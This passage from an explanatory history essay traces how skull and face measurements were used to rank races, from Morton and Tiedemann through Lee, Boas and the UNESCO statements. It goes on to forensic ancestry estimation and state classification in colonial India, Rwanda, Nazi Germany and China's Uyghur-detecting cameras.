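The evidence for biased measurement is therefore weak, though Mitchell has not disproved it. Kaplan and colleagues think both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Skulls that happened to reach Philadelphia do not represent whole populations, and "the average Native American skull" has no clear meaning after disease and killing had destroyed many peoples and left others. They also calculated that the variance in volume among individuals in Morton's collection was 44 times the variance among his races, so he could have learned almost nothing about a skull's size from its race.

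### Tiedemann's ranges and Morton's averages

Friedrich Tiedemann, an anatomist at Heidelberg and an opponent of slavery, published a similar study in 1836, three years before *Crania Americana*. He weighed each skull empty, filled it with millet seed and weighed it again. The difference gave its capacity in ounces of seed. He published the figures for 248 skulls but never calculated an average for any race. Mitchell calculated the averages from Tiedemann's data, and they appear below beside Morton's averages for 1839.

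| Race | Tiedemann's skulls | Average (ounces) | Smallest to largest (ounces) | Morton's average (cubic inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.81–57.49 | 87 |
| Native American | 27 | 39.15 | 31.84–59.00 | 80 |
| Malay | 43 | 38.56 | 19.35–49.22 | 81 |
| Mongolian | 20 | 38.41 | 25.04–49.17 | 83 |
| African | 41 | 37.17 | 24.96–54.32 | 78 |

Caucasians rank first and Africans last in both Morton's and Tiedemann's figures, but the order in between differs. The gap between first and last is about 6% of the Caucasian average in Tiedemann's data and 10% in Morton's.

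Tiedemann compared the ranges and found that they overlapped almost completely, with the African skulls holding about 25 to 54 ounces of seed and the Caucasian skulls about 28 to 57. The gap of 2.42 ounces between their averages is about a twelfth of either range, and the largest African skull held nearly 15 ounces more than the average Caucasian one. Tiedemann concluded that neither anatomy nor physiology could justify placing Africans below Europeans in morals or intellect. Morton's table also gave the largest and smallest skulls of each race, but he ranked the races by their averages, and neither man explained why his statistic was the right one.

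Both averages and ranges can mislead. An average doesn't show how much individuals differ, so a reader who sees only "87" and "78" may imagine that nearly every Caucasian skull was larger than nearly every African one. A range depends on only two skulls, the largest and the smallest, so two groups can have almost the same range even when most members of one are larger than most members of the other. Carl Gustav Carus, a German anatomist who believed in permanent racial differences, used this weakness to argue against Tiedemann. He counted the skulls that held more than 40 ounces and found 64 of 141 Caucasian skulls (45%) but only 6 of 54 African ones (11%).

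Tiedemann knew that his sample contained more very large Caucasian skulls. He suggested that Africans had smaller bodies, though he admitted he lacked exact figures, and noted that most of his African skulls came from enslaved people, who he thought had lived in worse conditions. These suggestions were reasonable, and Morton did not make similar allowances for the races he ranked low.

But Tiedemann, like his opponents, believed that brain size was closely connected with the powers of the mind. His case for equality therefore depended on finding that brains were about equally large, although people are entitled to equal treatment whether or not their skulls are the same size. If a better sample had shown a clear difference, slaveholders could have used his reasoning against him. Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's “Rule” in Humans?*, argues that Gould took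 a similar risk when he insisted that all races have roughly equal cranial capacities.

### Sex, body size and climate

Morton could not reliably tell men's skulls from women's, and this alone could have produced gaps like those in his table. Suppose two populations have the same skull sizes, averaging 90 cubic inches for men and 80 for women. A sample of seven men and three women from one population would average 87 cubic inches, and a sample of three men and seven women from the other would average 83. Morton reported these same averages for Caucasians and Mongolians in 1839.

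Sir William Hamilton, who had used the frontal sinuses to argue against phrenology, raised this objection in 1850. Richards quotes him as saying that women's brains weighed about four ounces less than men's on average, which made it "impossible to compare national skulls with national skulls". In a conference poster, also titled *Remeasuring Man*, Weisberg reports that the skulls Morton labelled as African men are larger on average than those he labelled as Caucasian men. Even this comparison is doubtful, because anatomists relied partly on size to decide which skulls were male.

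Lewis and colleagues reply that Morton did not collect the skulls himself, so he could hardly have manipulated the balance of the sexes. This is a fair defence of his honesty but not of his averages, because an uneven mix of men and women distorts a comparison even if no one intended it.

Body size also affects the comparison, because larger people tend to have larger heads and brains. Morton mostly had skulls without skeletons, so he could not adjust for body size. Mitchell told Penn Today that this may be the biggest fault in the research, since without body size "there is no meaningful way to compare your data".

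Body size in turn varies with climate. A large, rounded body has less surface for its mass, so it loses heat more slowly. In the 1840s the German biologist Carl Bergmann observed that larger animal species generally live farther north, a pattern now called Bergmann's rule. Lewis and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern in human skulls. They also note that Native American peoples, who lived at almost every latitude, cover the full range of average skull capacities.

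Asher tested whether Morton and Tiedemann could have seen this in their own data by grouping the skulls by latitude instead of race and averaging the sizes at each degree. In the northern hemisphere, skulls from farther north tended to be larger. For two northern latitudes picked at random, the more northerly has the larger average about 63% of the time in Morton's data and 69% in Tiedemann's. The pattern did not hold in the southern hemisphere, where both men had few skulls from cold regions, and it was not statistically significant in North America alone. Nutrition and the history of each population also affect skull size.

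Still, this is a real pattern in data that Kaplan and colleagues thought useless for any meaningful conclusion, and race played no part in finding it. Asher also found no statistically significant difference between Morton's 37 European skulls and his 21 from sub-Saharan Africa. But in a modern collection with many more skulls, he found that European skulls were larger on average than those from most other regions. Populations do differ in average skull size, and Gould was wrong to deny it.

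### From volume to intelligence

Morton's ranking also depended on populations with larger skulls being more intelligent, but he had no evidence for this. He paired his skull volumes with travellers' opinions of each race, which were often contemptuous and not based on any measurement. He did not compare skull size with ability in people whose abilities were known, as the British mathematician Alice Lee later did.

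Later research does not show that differences in average brain size between races reflect differences in intelligence. Janet Monge, one of the anthropologists who remeasured the skulls in 2011, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that brain size had "no really good association with intelligence". Asher cites research in which people with larger brains did somewhat better on intelligence tests, but a link between individuals does not explain a difference between groups. Pupils who revise longer may get higher marks than their classmates, but if one class does better than another, the reason could be that it sat an easier paper. Asher points out that professional heavyweight wrestlers have larger brains on average than mathematicians because they are larger people.

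Lewis and colleagues end their paper by arguing that good methods can protect results from a scientist's prejudices. This is true of the skull volumes, because lead shot gave nearly the same result whoever poured it, and a modern scanner would be better still. But Morton's prejudices could still affect how he grouped the skulls, which averages he chose and how he interpreted them, and more accurate measurement would not have corrected any of this.

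Some readers nevertheless took the accuracy of the measurements as support for the ranking. In 2003 the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who argued that races differ in intelligence because of brain size, co-wrote an article saying that Morton's results "have stood the test of time". Kaplan and colleagues report that members of the white supremacist website Stormfront celebrated the 2011 remeasurement as soon as it appeared. The remeasurement had confirmed the volumes of 308 skulls, but neither Morton nor the people who checked his work knew how intelligent any of the skulls' owners had been.

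## Franz Boas's immigrant study and the end of racial typology in anthropology

Alice Lee (1858–1939), who taught mathematics and physics at Bedford College, a women's college in London, studied living people, whose abilities could be known, unlike those of the people whose skulls Morton had measured. She could not use lead shot as he had, so she estimated skull capacity from the outside of the head. *Data for the Problem of Evolution in Man* (Lee and Pearson, 1901) describes her method. The paper grew out of Lee's doctoral thesis, and the statistician Karl Pearson edited it.

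### Alice Lee and the anatomists' heads

Lee took skulls whose capacity other researchers had measured directly, and worked out how it depended on length, breadth and height. For living people she subtracted 11 millimetres from each measurement to allow for skin and flesh. Her formula for men, with lengths in millimetres and capacity in cubic centimetres, was:

capacity = 0.000337 × (length − 11) × (breadth − 11) × (height − 11) + 406

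For a head 198 millimetres long, 155 broad and 131 high, the formula gives a cranial capacity of about 1,495 cubic centimetres. When Lee estimated the capacity of individual skulls from their dimensions, the average error was 3% to 4%.

In June 1898, 35 anatomists at a meeting in Dublin had their heads measured. Lee ranked them by estimated skull capacity, from 1,813 cubic centimetres down to 1,372. The top 18 averaged 1,601 and the other 17 averaged 1,468. The difference of 133 cubic centimetres, or about 8 cubic inches, is nearly as large as the gap between the first and last races in Morton's 1839 table. Yet Lee thought only "a bold man" would call the first group more intelligent. Julius Kollmann, whom she considered one of the ablest living anthropologists, had the smallest estimated capacity.

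She also estimated the skull capacities of 30 Bedford College students and of 25 members of staff at University College London, among whom Pearson ranked 18th. She sorted the students by their work into ten clever, ten medium and ten dull, and found no correspondence between these groups and skull size. Half of these women had a larger estimated capacity than Kollmann.

These groups were small, and nearly everyone in them was academically able, which makes any correlation harder to see. Similarly, height seems to matter little among professional basketball players because few short people become professionals. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) used much larger samples. Among about 1,000 Cambridge graduates, the correlation between earning an honours degree and head size was 0.086 for length and 0.045 for breadth. The larger correlation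 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Among 2,005 schoolboys, the correlation between intelligence and the height of the head was 0.016. The researchers concluded that nobody could predict a person's intellect from such measurements with even moderate confidence. Later research found a weak link between brain size and test scores, which is compatible with these results.

Lee's examiners resisted her thesis. According to MacTutor's *Alice Elizabeth Lee*, one of them, the anatomist Sir William Turner, was among the 35 men in her table and had a smaller skull than most of them. Another examiner thought Pearson must have done most of the work. But Lee received her doctorate in 1899.

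She wrote cautiously that, since skull capacity was not closely related to ability in individuals, it was "quite conceivably not correlated with racial ability" either. Her results discredited skull capacity as a proxy for intelligence, but she had not given up the idea of ranking races. She still called the Ainu of northern Japan "primitive" and suspected that the folds of the brain might distinguish the races where its size did not.

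### Boas's measurements in New York

Whereas Lee tested whether head size indicated ability, Franz Boas (1858–1942), a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, tested whether head shape reliably indicated race. He concentrated on the cephalic index, which is head breadth as a percentage of head length. A head 150 millimetres broad and 180 long has an index of about 83. Anthropologists valued the index because they believed that people inherited it and that surroundings and customs did not alter it. If they were right, they could use it to trace a race across thousands of years.

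In March 1908 Boas proposed a study to the United States Immigration Commission, which Congress had set up the year before. He presented it as a way to learn whether the country would absorb newcomers from southern and eastern Europe as it had absorbed earlier immigrants. He first hoped to measure 120,000 people. *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, 2003) reports that he and 13 assistants measured 17,821 immigrants and their children in New York between 1908 and 1910. The sample included about 6,000 East European Jews, about 3,000 each of Bohemians, Sicilians and Neapolitans, and smaller numbers of Poles, Hungarians and Scots. Roughly 40% of the participants were born in the United States.

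Boas mainly compared children born in Europe with American-born children of the same group. American-born Jewish boys had heads 2.2 millimetres longer and 1.8 millimetres narrower than those born in Europe, so their cephalic index was 2 points lower. American-born Sicilian boys had shorter and slightly broader heads than those born in Europe, and their index was 1.3 points higher.

Gravlee and colleagues recalculated the averages from the surviving records of 7,602 people aged 25 and under, adjusting for age and sex.

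| Group | Index, born in Europe | Index, born in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| East European Jewish | 84.61 | 82.94 | −1.67 |
| Sicilian | 78.95 | 80.31 | +1.36 |
| Scottish | 79.45 | 78.36 | −1.09 |
| Bohemian | 85.92 | 84.97 | −0.95 |
| Central Italian | 82.06 | 82.96 | +0.90 |
| Hungarian and Slovak | 85.35 | 84.78 | −0.57 |
| Polish | 84.42 | 84.32 | −0.10 |

The differences in the four largest groups (Jews, Sicilians, Bohemians and central Italians) are very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is borderline for the Scots and for the Hungarians and Slovaks, and there is no evidence of a difference for the Poles. But these three samples were so small that the test would probably have missed a modest change.

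Boas found his result so surprising that he looked for ways it could be wrong. If life in America was changing the children's heads, the change should be greater when the mother had lived there longer. He therefore compared American-born children born less than ten years after their mothers arrived with those born more than ten years after, and reported larger changes in the second group.

This pattern could also have arisen if different kinds of people had emigrated in different years, so Boas compared children with their own parents. Children born in America differed more from their parents than children born in Europe did.

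Head shapes might also have been changing in Europe. The parents of a 15-year-old born in New York had left Europe more than 15 years earlier, while the parents of a 15-year-old born in Sicily had left more recently. Boas therefore compared children born in Europe in a given year with the American-born children of women who had left Europe that same year, and found that the differences remained.

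### Why a small shift mattered

The changes were only a millimetre or two, but racial typology depended on there being none. The average index of the Jewish group was 5.7 points higher than that of the Sicilians among children born in Europe, but only 2.6 points higher among those born in America. More than half of a supposedly permanent racial difference had disappeared in one generation, without intermarriage between the two groups.

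This also made older skulls harder to interpret. If archaeologists found long skulls in the lower layer of a cemetery and rounder ones above, a typologist would infer that a new race had arrived. After Boas's study, the archaeologists would also have to consider whether the same people had changed their diet or how they cared for their babies.

Boas wrote that, if heads could change, the immigrants' "whole bodily and mental make-up" might change too. This went beyond his evidence because, like Morton, he had not measured anyone's mind.

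Gravlee and colleagues report that the Immigration Commission dismissed Boas's conclusions. Other critics blamed careless measurement, or suggested that many of the children were illegitimate and so did not resemble their supposed fathers. In 1924 Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe, where most of the people Boas measured had come from. In 1928 Boas answered his critics by publishing 504 pages of handwritten raw data.

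### The reanalyses of Boas's data

Few researchers used Boas's data until two teams entered them into computers around 2000. In his 2001 master's thesis, *Reassessment of Cranial Plasticity in Man*, Corey Sparks found that the differences between parents and their American-born children were negligible compared with those between ethnic groups. In 2002 he and his supervisor, Richard Jantz, published a paper concluding that Boas had been wrong. Gravlee and colleagues concluded the next year that he had been largely right.

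The two teams' numbers largely agree. In the table above, the largest gap between two groups born in Europe is 7 points, between Bohemians and Sicilians, while the largest difference by birthplace within a group is 1.7 points. Ethnic group therefore predicts a person's cephalic index far better than birthplace does. Sparks and Jantz were right about this, but even a small change was enough for Boas, who needed to show only that the index could change.

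Sparks and Jantz also estimated the heritability of head length at 0.55 and of head breadth at 0.61. Heritability is the share of the variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. It does not show how far a trait can change. If a village school began serving lunch and every child grew 3 centimetres taller than they otherwise would have, the children of tall parents would still be the tallest, and heritability would stay the same. A recent genetic study, *Joint multi-ancestry and admixed GWAS reveals the complex genetics behind human cranial vault shape*, therefore treats high heritability and Boas's result as compatible.

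Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, in *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form*, also criticise Sparks and Jantz for splitting the children by group and single year of age, which left many samples too small to compare. Sparks and Jantz ran 156 tests of head measurements and counted a result as significant only if chance alone would produce it once in a thousand tests. Eleven tests of the cephalic index were still significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result in all 156 tests, so these figures support Boas more than they contradict him.

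Some of Boas's own checks supported his conclusion more strongly than others. Gravlee and colleagues found that the time between a mother's arrival and her child's birth explained less than 2% of the variation in the index in every group. The comparison with parents was more convincing. The correlation between mother and child was 0.57 for children born in Europe and 0.38 for those born in America, as expected if the move had altered the children's heads.

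The cause of the change is less certain. Boas knew that Jewish families in eastern Europe swaddled their babies and laid them down in a way that could affect the shape of the head, and that they gave this up in America. *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?* (Jantz and Logan, 2010) found that the difference between Jewish children born in Europe and those born in America appeared before the age of five and then stayed constant, which fits this explanation. Sicilian children had similar heads at five, wherever they were born, and diverged later. Jantz and Logan attribute this to poor growth in New York, but Jantz had earlier interpreted the same pattern as a sign that conditions had changed in Sicily, in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation* (2004).

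If Jantz and Logan are right, Boas was wrong to suggest at first that a single American environment pushed every group towards the same head shape. By 1912 he doubted that the groups would ever become identical and thought that heads could change only within limits. But infant care and poor growth are not racial inheritance either. If laying babies down differently can change the cephalic index, the index partly reflects custom, which the typologists had denied.

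### The UNESCO statements

Many anthropologists went on sorting people into types after Boas's study, and Nazi officials used such types to decide whom to persecute. Biologists found a better alternative in genetics. *Antiracism and the uses of science in the post-World War II*, a history based on UNESCO's archives, describes how they replaced the idea of race with that of a population in the 1930s and 1940s. A typologist imagines an ideal member of each race and treats everyone else as an imperfect copy. A population geneticist instead compares how common a trait is in different groups, and might find that 10% of people in one town and 20% in another have a certain blood group. Neither town has a "typical" resident, and the percentages can change over time.

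In December 1949 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, brought eight experts, most of them sociologists and anthropologists, to Paris to define race. Ashley Montagu, a British-American anthropologist who had studied under Boas, wrote most of the draft overnight, according to Duedahl's *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities*. He hoped to discredit the concept of race so thoroughly that no government could use it again. The final text, published in July 1950, called race "less a biological fact than a social myth".

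UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952) reports that physical anthropologists and geneticists accepted the text's general spirit and main conclusions, but thought it confused biological race with the social idea of race. They also said no one had proved that races did not differ mentally. They most often criticised the claim that biology supported universal brotherhood because people are born with a drive to cooperate.

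Their objection about mental differences was sound, because a lack of evidence for a difference does not prove there is none. Morris Ginsberg, a sociologist on the 1949 panel, had already warned his colleagues to keep human moral equality separate from factual claims about human beings.

In June 1951 UNESCO convened 12 physical anthropologists and geneticists, preferring those who had criticised its first statement on race. They kept race as a "classificatory device" and wrote that most anthropologists recognised at least three major groups. They found no basis for believing that these groups differed in inborn intellectual or emotional capacity, but left open the possibility that some capacities were more common in one group than in another. They also wrote that equal rights do not depend on people being equally gifted. This principle avoided the weakness in Tiedemann's argument for equality,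 which relied on similar skull sizes.

The 1951 panel dropped racial ranking because the evidence for it did not meet ordinary scientific standards. To rank races by intellect, a scientist would have to measure intellect the same way in each group and then show that any difference was inherited. Morton had done neither. Later psychologists used intelligence tests, but the panel noted that scores differed very little between groups raised in similar surroundings. Even where psychologists reported the largest gaps, some members of the lower-scoring group scored above the higher-scoring group's average, so race was a poor guide to a person's ability even if the gaps were real.

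UNESCO sent the new text to other scientists and published their criticisms with it. In a 2019 statement, American biological anthropologists rejected the ranking of races, and they also rejected the division of humanity into biological races, which the 1951 panel had kept.

### Evidence and revulsion at Nazism

Historians disagree about how much of this change was due to evidence. In 1973 William Provine argued that geneticists had stopped warning against interracial marriage by about 1950, although they had learned little new about the subject. He thought revulsion at Nazism was the main reason. Elazar Barkan, in *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992), dates much of the decline in Britain and the United States to the years between the wars and attributes it partly to the scientists' politics and backgrounds.

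The order of events supports part of each account. Lee and Boas published their results decades before the Nazi genocide, so the genocide cannot explain why they doubted the old measurements. But their results were not enough to make scientific bodies reject racial ranking publicly. The war explains much better why the United Nations wanted a statement in 1949. *UNESCO and the Statements on Race in the Making* similarly argues that the new consensus was rooted in biology but also depended on stronger norms against racism.

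Revulsion at Nazism left some questions open, though. *Antiracism and the uses of science* shows that the experts disagreed about race and behaviour even at the 1949 meeting. The 1950 text would probably have stood if opposition to Nazism had been all that mattered, but within a year scientists who shared its aims rejected some of its claims because the evidence was too weak.

### Estimating ancestry from skulls

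Anthropologists still measure skulls to study how past populations were related. Jantz cites research that found that differences in skull shape broadly follow genetic differences between populations. Forensic anthropologists also use skulls to help the police identify human remains. They estimate age, sex and height, and in the United States often ancestry.

Many of them use Fordisc, a program that Jantz and Stephen Ousley introduced in 1993. The anthropologist enters measurements of the unknown skull, such as its length, its breadth and the width of the nose. The program compares these with measurements from the skulls of people whose origins are known. It gives more weight to the measurements that best separate the reference groups, then calculates which group the skull most resembles.

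In 1992 the anthropologist Norman Sauer asked why forensic anthropologists were so good at identifying races if races do not exist. He answered that they predict the racial label other people gave someone in life. The ancestors of many Americans came from widely separated parts of the world, such as West Africa and north-western Europe. Average skull shapes differ between these regions, so the labels correlate to some extent with skull shape.

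If a person's population is missing from the reference collection, the program can misclassify them as a member of the nearest group it has. Skull shape also changes across generations. Jantz studied 611 white Americans born between 1850 and 1970 and found that the height of the braincase rose from about 88% to 92% of a measure of its overall size, while its base became narrower. He found a similar change in Black Americans, and wrote that changes this large "would astonish Boas". A program that relied on nineteenth-century skulls could therefore misclassify people who died recently.

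In 2020 the forensic anthropologists Jonathan Bethard and Elizabeth DiGangi called on their colleagues to stop estimating ancestry. They argued that the practice sustains belief in biological races and might hinder identification if investigators put less effort into cases once they thought the victim was not white. Its defenders reply that the estimates help identify the dead. In 2021 Ann Ross and Marin Pilloud proposed a middle course called "population affinity", in which anthropologists compare skulls with more specific populations instead of sorting them into a few continental groups.

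Forensic estimates have an advantage over Morton's ranking because a later identification can show whether they were right. Their usefulness depends on their accuracy. Suppose the police have 200 missing people on file and an ancestry estimate reduces the list to 40. They have far fewer names to check, but if such estimates are right 80% of the time, then in one case in five the right name is among the 160 they set aside.

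## States that sorted people by appearance, from colonial India to ethnicity-detecting cameras

Governments have put people into ethnic groups and used the labels to rank them, restrict them and sometimes kill them. Officials in British India, Belgian-ruled Rwanda and Nazi Germany relied mainly on opinion, people's own statements and family records. Measurement usually played a smaller part, although popular accounts often picture officials using calipers. Chinese police forces have since ordered cameras whose software labels passers-by as Uyghur from their faces alone.

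### Risley's nasal index and the 1901 census

India's castes are hereditary groups that traditionally marry among themselves and hold different social ranks. Herbert Risley (1851–1911), a British official in Bengal, thought they had grown out of race, while some other officials thought they had grown out of occupations. In his account, narrow-nosed invaders called Aryans had conquered a broad-nosed native population, and the highest castes had mixed with it least.

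His main evidence was the nasal index, a measure that History Cafe's *The Census Man* credits to the French anthropologist Paul Topinard:

nasal index = breadth of nose ÷ height of nose × 100

A nose 35 millimetres broad and 50 high has a nasal index of 70. Topinard associated low values with Europeans and high ones with Africans and Melanesians. In 1891, Risley published four volumes on the tribes and castes of Bengal that combined body measurements with descriptions of customs, according to UCLA's *Sir Herbert Hope Risley*. He claimed that the broader a caste's average nose, the lower its social rank.

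Risley became commissioner for the 1901 census of India. The previous census had grouped castes by occupation, but The Daily Star reported that he told his staff to rank them by "social precedence". The main test, according to ThePrint, was whether Brahmins, the priestly castes at the top, would accept water from a caste's members. Risley mostly took the word of high-caste officials, who were usually Brahmins themselves. Although the ranking was not based on nose measurements, he then defended it by pointing out that it matched the order of the nasal index.

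This match is weak evidence because of how Risley chose his subjects. *Measuring hierarchy*, a history of Indian anthropometry, reports that later statisticians criticised him for selecting "standard types" of each caste and rejecting outliers. If a measurer expects low-caste men to have broad noses and rejects narrow-nosed men as untypical, the average will be broad whatever the caste looks like.

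Measurements in Bombay only partly supported Risley. Three Brahmin castes had the narrowest noses, as he would have predicted. But the Mahars, one of the lowest castes in the region, shared a low cephalic index with two groups of Brahmins. In 1931 *Indian Antiquary Vol 60* (Temple, Oldham and colleagues) rejected the nasal index as a sign of caste.

The census gave castes an official rank, but the anthropologist C. J. Fuller has argued that Risley's race theory had little effect on colonial policy. The theory had more influence among educated Indians. Ramprasad Chanda, a Calcutta schoolmaster, objected to Risley's view that Bengalis were of mixed Mongolian and Dravidian origin. He measured Brahmins himself in 1909 and 1910 and concluded that upper-caste Bengalis descended from a separate branch of the Aryans. Chanda could dispute Risley's results because Risley had published them, but he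 did not question the assumption that nose and head measurements could reveal a caste's origins.

### Rwanda's identity booklets

Colonial writers divided the people of Rwanda into Hutu (the large majority), Tutsi and Twa. Vervust (2012) cites some who called them distinct ethnic groups and others who called them distinct races. The three groups shared a language, and families could move between Hutu and Tutsi as they gained or lost wealth. Many Europeans nonetheless imagined the Tutsi as a tall, narrow-nosed race of immigrants born to rule.

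The historian Alison Des Forges wrote in 1999 that Belgian officials in Rwanda registered people by asking each of them to declare a group. Appearance left too many cases unclear, and family trees took too long to trace. About 15% of people declared themselves Tutsi. In popular stories, officials measured everyone's nose or registered anyone with ten cows as a Tutsi. Anthropologists did measure some Rwandans, and cattle may have settled some doubtful cases, but neither story explains well how officials registered a whole population.

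In Rwanda, the Belgians also issued booklets rather than cards. *Rwanda: Identity Papers under Belgian Colonial Occupation* describes them as portable personal files of 16 to 24 pages, which officials introduced mainly to identify men and check that they had paid their taxes. The holder's "racial-ethnic" group was one entry among many. According to the same history, mass distribution began in the second half of 1930 and cards appeared only after independence. Kwibuka, a Rwandan memorial site, instead dates identity cards to 1932.

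Registration required no measurements, but the written entry made it harder for families to change groups, and the administration reserved most official posts and higher education for Tutsi. After independence in 1962, Hutu-led governments kept the ethnic entry and used quotas to limit the number of Tutsi in schools and jobs.

In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militiamen checked identity cards at roadblocks and killed people whose cards said "Tutsi". Eulade Rwigema, a survivor whose wife and children were murdered, said his card had been used to identify and persecute him, according to Ramapo College. The college adds that listing ethnicity on cards does not automatically lead to genocide but can make it easier.

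The killers did not fully trust the cards. *Papers to Ward Off the Threat*, a study of identity cards in the genocide, explains that some Tutsi had falsified their ethnic entries to get around the quotas. From 1990, the extremist press warned readers about falsified cards. During the genocide there were many rules for checking cards, but people also decided who was a Tutsi in other ways.

### Grandparents and ear measurements in Nazi Germany

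Nazi law defined Jews by descent. A regulation of November 1935 classified anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as a Jew, and it counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to a Jewish religious community. An official could apply this rule without seeing the person. A fair-haired man with the long skull that typologists admired was still legally a Jew if registers showed that he had three Jewish grandparents. He lost his citizenship and could not marry a non-Jewish German, and officials later used the same definition to help decide whom to deport.

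The Nazis had to use religious records to identify Jews, despite their constant talk of blood and race, because no bodily measurement could separate Jews from other Germans. Ehrenreich describes in *The Nazi Ancestral Proof* (2007) how the regime required Germans to prove their "Aryan" ancestry. Professional genealogists at the Reich Genealogical Authority supplied the proof and ruled on it.

Anthropologists examined bodies mainly when the records were missing or disputed. For example, if a man had three Jewish grandparents on paper but his mother swore that his real father was a non-Jewish neighbour, the authorities could order an examination. Teschler-Nicola (2004), in *History of Racial Assessment*, reports that examiners compared 120 to 130 physical traits, including the lines on the fingertips and the shape of the ears, nose and lips. A photograph in the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Establishing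 racial descent* shows someone measuring an ear at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology. An archive holds 247 racial certificates that one Frankfurt institute completed between 1936 and 1945.

Children resemble their parents, so comparing a man with two possible fathers could provide weak evidence of paternity. But examiners also looked for supposedly Jewish traits, a practice with no scientific basis. The result could determine whether the person examined lived or died. Some people asked for an examination because it was their only chance of changing their legal status.

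Measurement played a larger part in the persecution of Sinti and Roma. In December 1938 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and police, ordered the Racial Hygiene Research Centre in Berlin to classify all Sinti and Roma in the Reich. *A comprehensive assessment*, an online history of the centre, recounts that its director, Robert Ritter, and his staff combined elaborate measurements with genealogy, forcing people to give information about their relatives. Police later used the centre's assessments when deporting Sinti and Roma to Auschwitz.

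### Software that labels people as Uyghur

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that the authorities there detained around a million people in camps and prisons. Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) concludes that the repression amounts to crimes against humanity.

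Several Chinese companies have built software that estimates from a face whether a person is Uyghur, which is biometric categorisation rather than recognition. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, explains that developers have to train such software on thousands of hand-labelled faces. Healy works for IPVM, an American firm that researches the surveillance industry, and wrote the report for a tribunal in London.

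In 2017 IPVM found a draft police standard that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes surveillance systems should detect. The ministry never published that draft, but a standard published the same year specified "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that the camera makers Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision helped write it. Police and local governments then named Uyghurs in requests to suppliers. Healy quotes requests from Yulin in the south, Suqian in the east and the north-western province of Gansu, all outside Xinjiang.

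The table gives some of the companies involved and their responses.

| Company | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii | A January 2018 report recorded that Megvii's "Uyghur alert" had passed a test on Huawei equipment | Huawei called it "simply a test"; Megvii denied designing products to label ethnic groups |
| Hikvision | A 2019 camera listing offered to distinguish Uyghur from Han faces | Admitted offering minority recognition, but said it had removed it |
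| Dahua | A 2019 document offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings" | Deleted a related software kit from its website after IPVM found it |
| Alibaba | A guide to its cloud service listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" as something the software could detect | Admitted developing the feature |

IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that researchers found the test report on Huawei's website. Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* says Huawei and Megvii both acknowledged that it was real. Huawei later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. This is hard to reconcile with a patent application that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed in July 2018, which described software that classifies passers-by as Han (China's majority group) or Uyghur. China's foreign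 ministry called the IPVM report "purely slander" and said that facial recognition did not target any ethnic group.

Reporting has also undermined Hikvision's denials. The company claimed to have phased out minority recognition in 2018, a year before IPVM found the camera listing. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that in December 2022 a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. According to The Register, the contract was for 210 cameras that would label people as "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur". In October 2023 Rollet and Kashga reported that a current Hikvision software guide still included the question "are they an ethnic minority". Hikvision deleted the guide after IPVM asked about it.

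Some of these programs mixed ethnicity with older racial categories. A 2020 software kit from Tiandy, another camera maker, sorted faces into "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". The first three resemble Blumenbach's varieties, and Tiandy added the fourth because of Chinese security policy.

### How much police have used it, and how well it works

A contract or software guide shows what someone wanted to buy or sell, but not whether the police used it. There is some direct evidence of use. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used a system 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghurs. By December 2020 IPVM had identified about a dozen police departments that used such software, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows the total.

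The accuracy is also uncertain. IPVM expected serious errors, noting that the 2017 draft standard required only 70% accuracy. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* quotes the company's claim of at least 90%. Even if that were true, the share of alarms that were correct would depend on the proportion of passers-by who are Uyghurs. If the software correctly classified 90% of Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct in an eastern city where 10 of every 10,000 passers-by are Uyghurs, compared with 88% in a town where 4,500 of every 10,000 are.

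Newer evidence shows that Chinese authorities still use ethnicity in surveillance, although much of that evidence is not about face analysis. Kang reports that officials in Xinjiang gave people risk scores out of 100 and deducted points for having a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur. In 2019 the American computer maker Dell and a Chinese surveillance company advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition". The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it used surveillance against terrorism and crime and did not target any ethnicity.

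In *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) reports that one trigger in Xinjiang's policing systems is whether someone "looks Uyghur". One of her examples is a vocational school that ordered 15 Hikvision face-recognition devices in 2024 to control entry to its buildings and canteen. The devices recognise individual students, so they are evidence of close surveillance but not of ethnicity detection.

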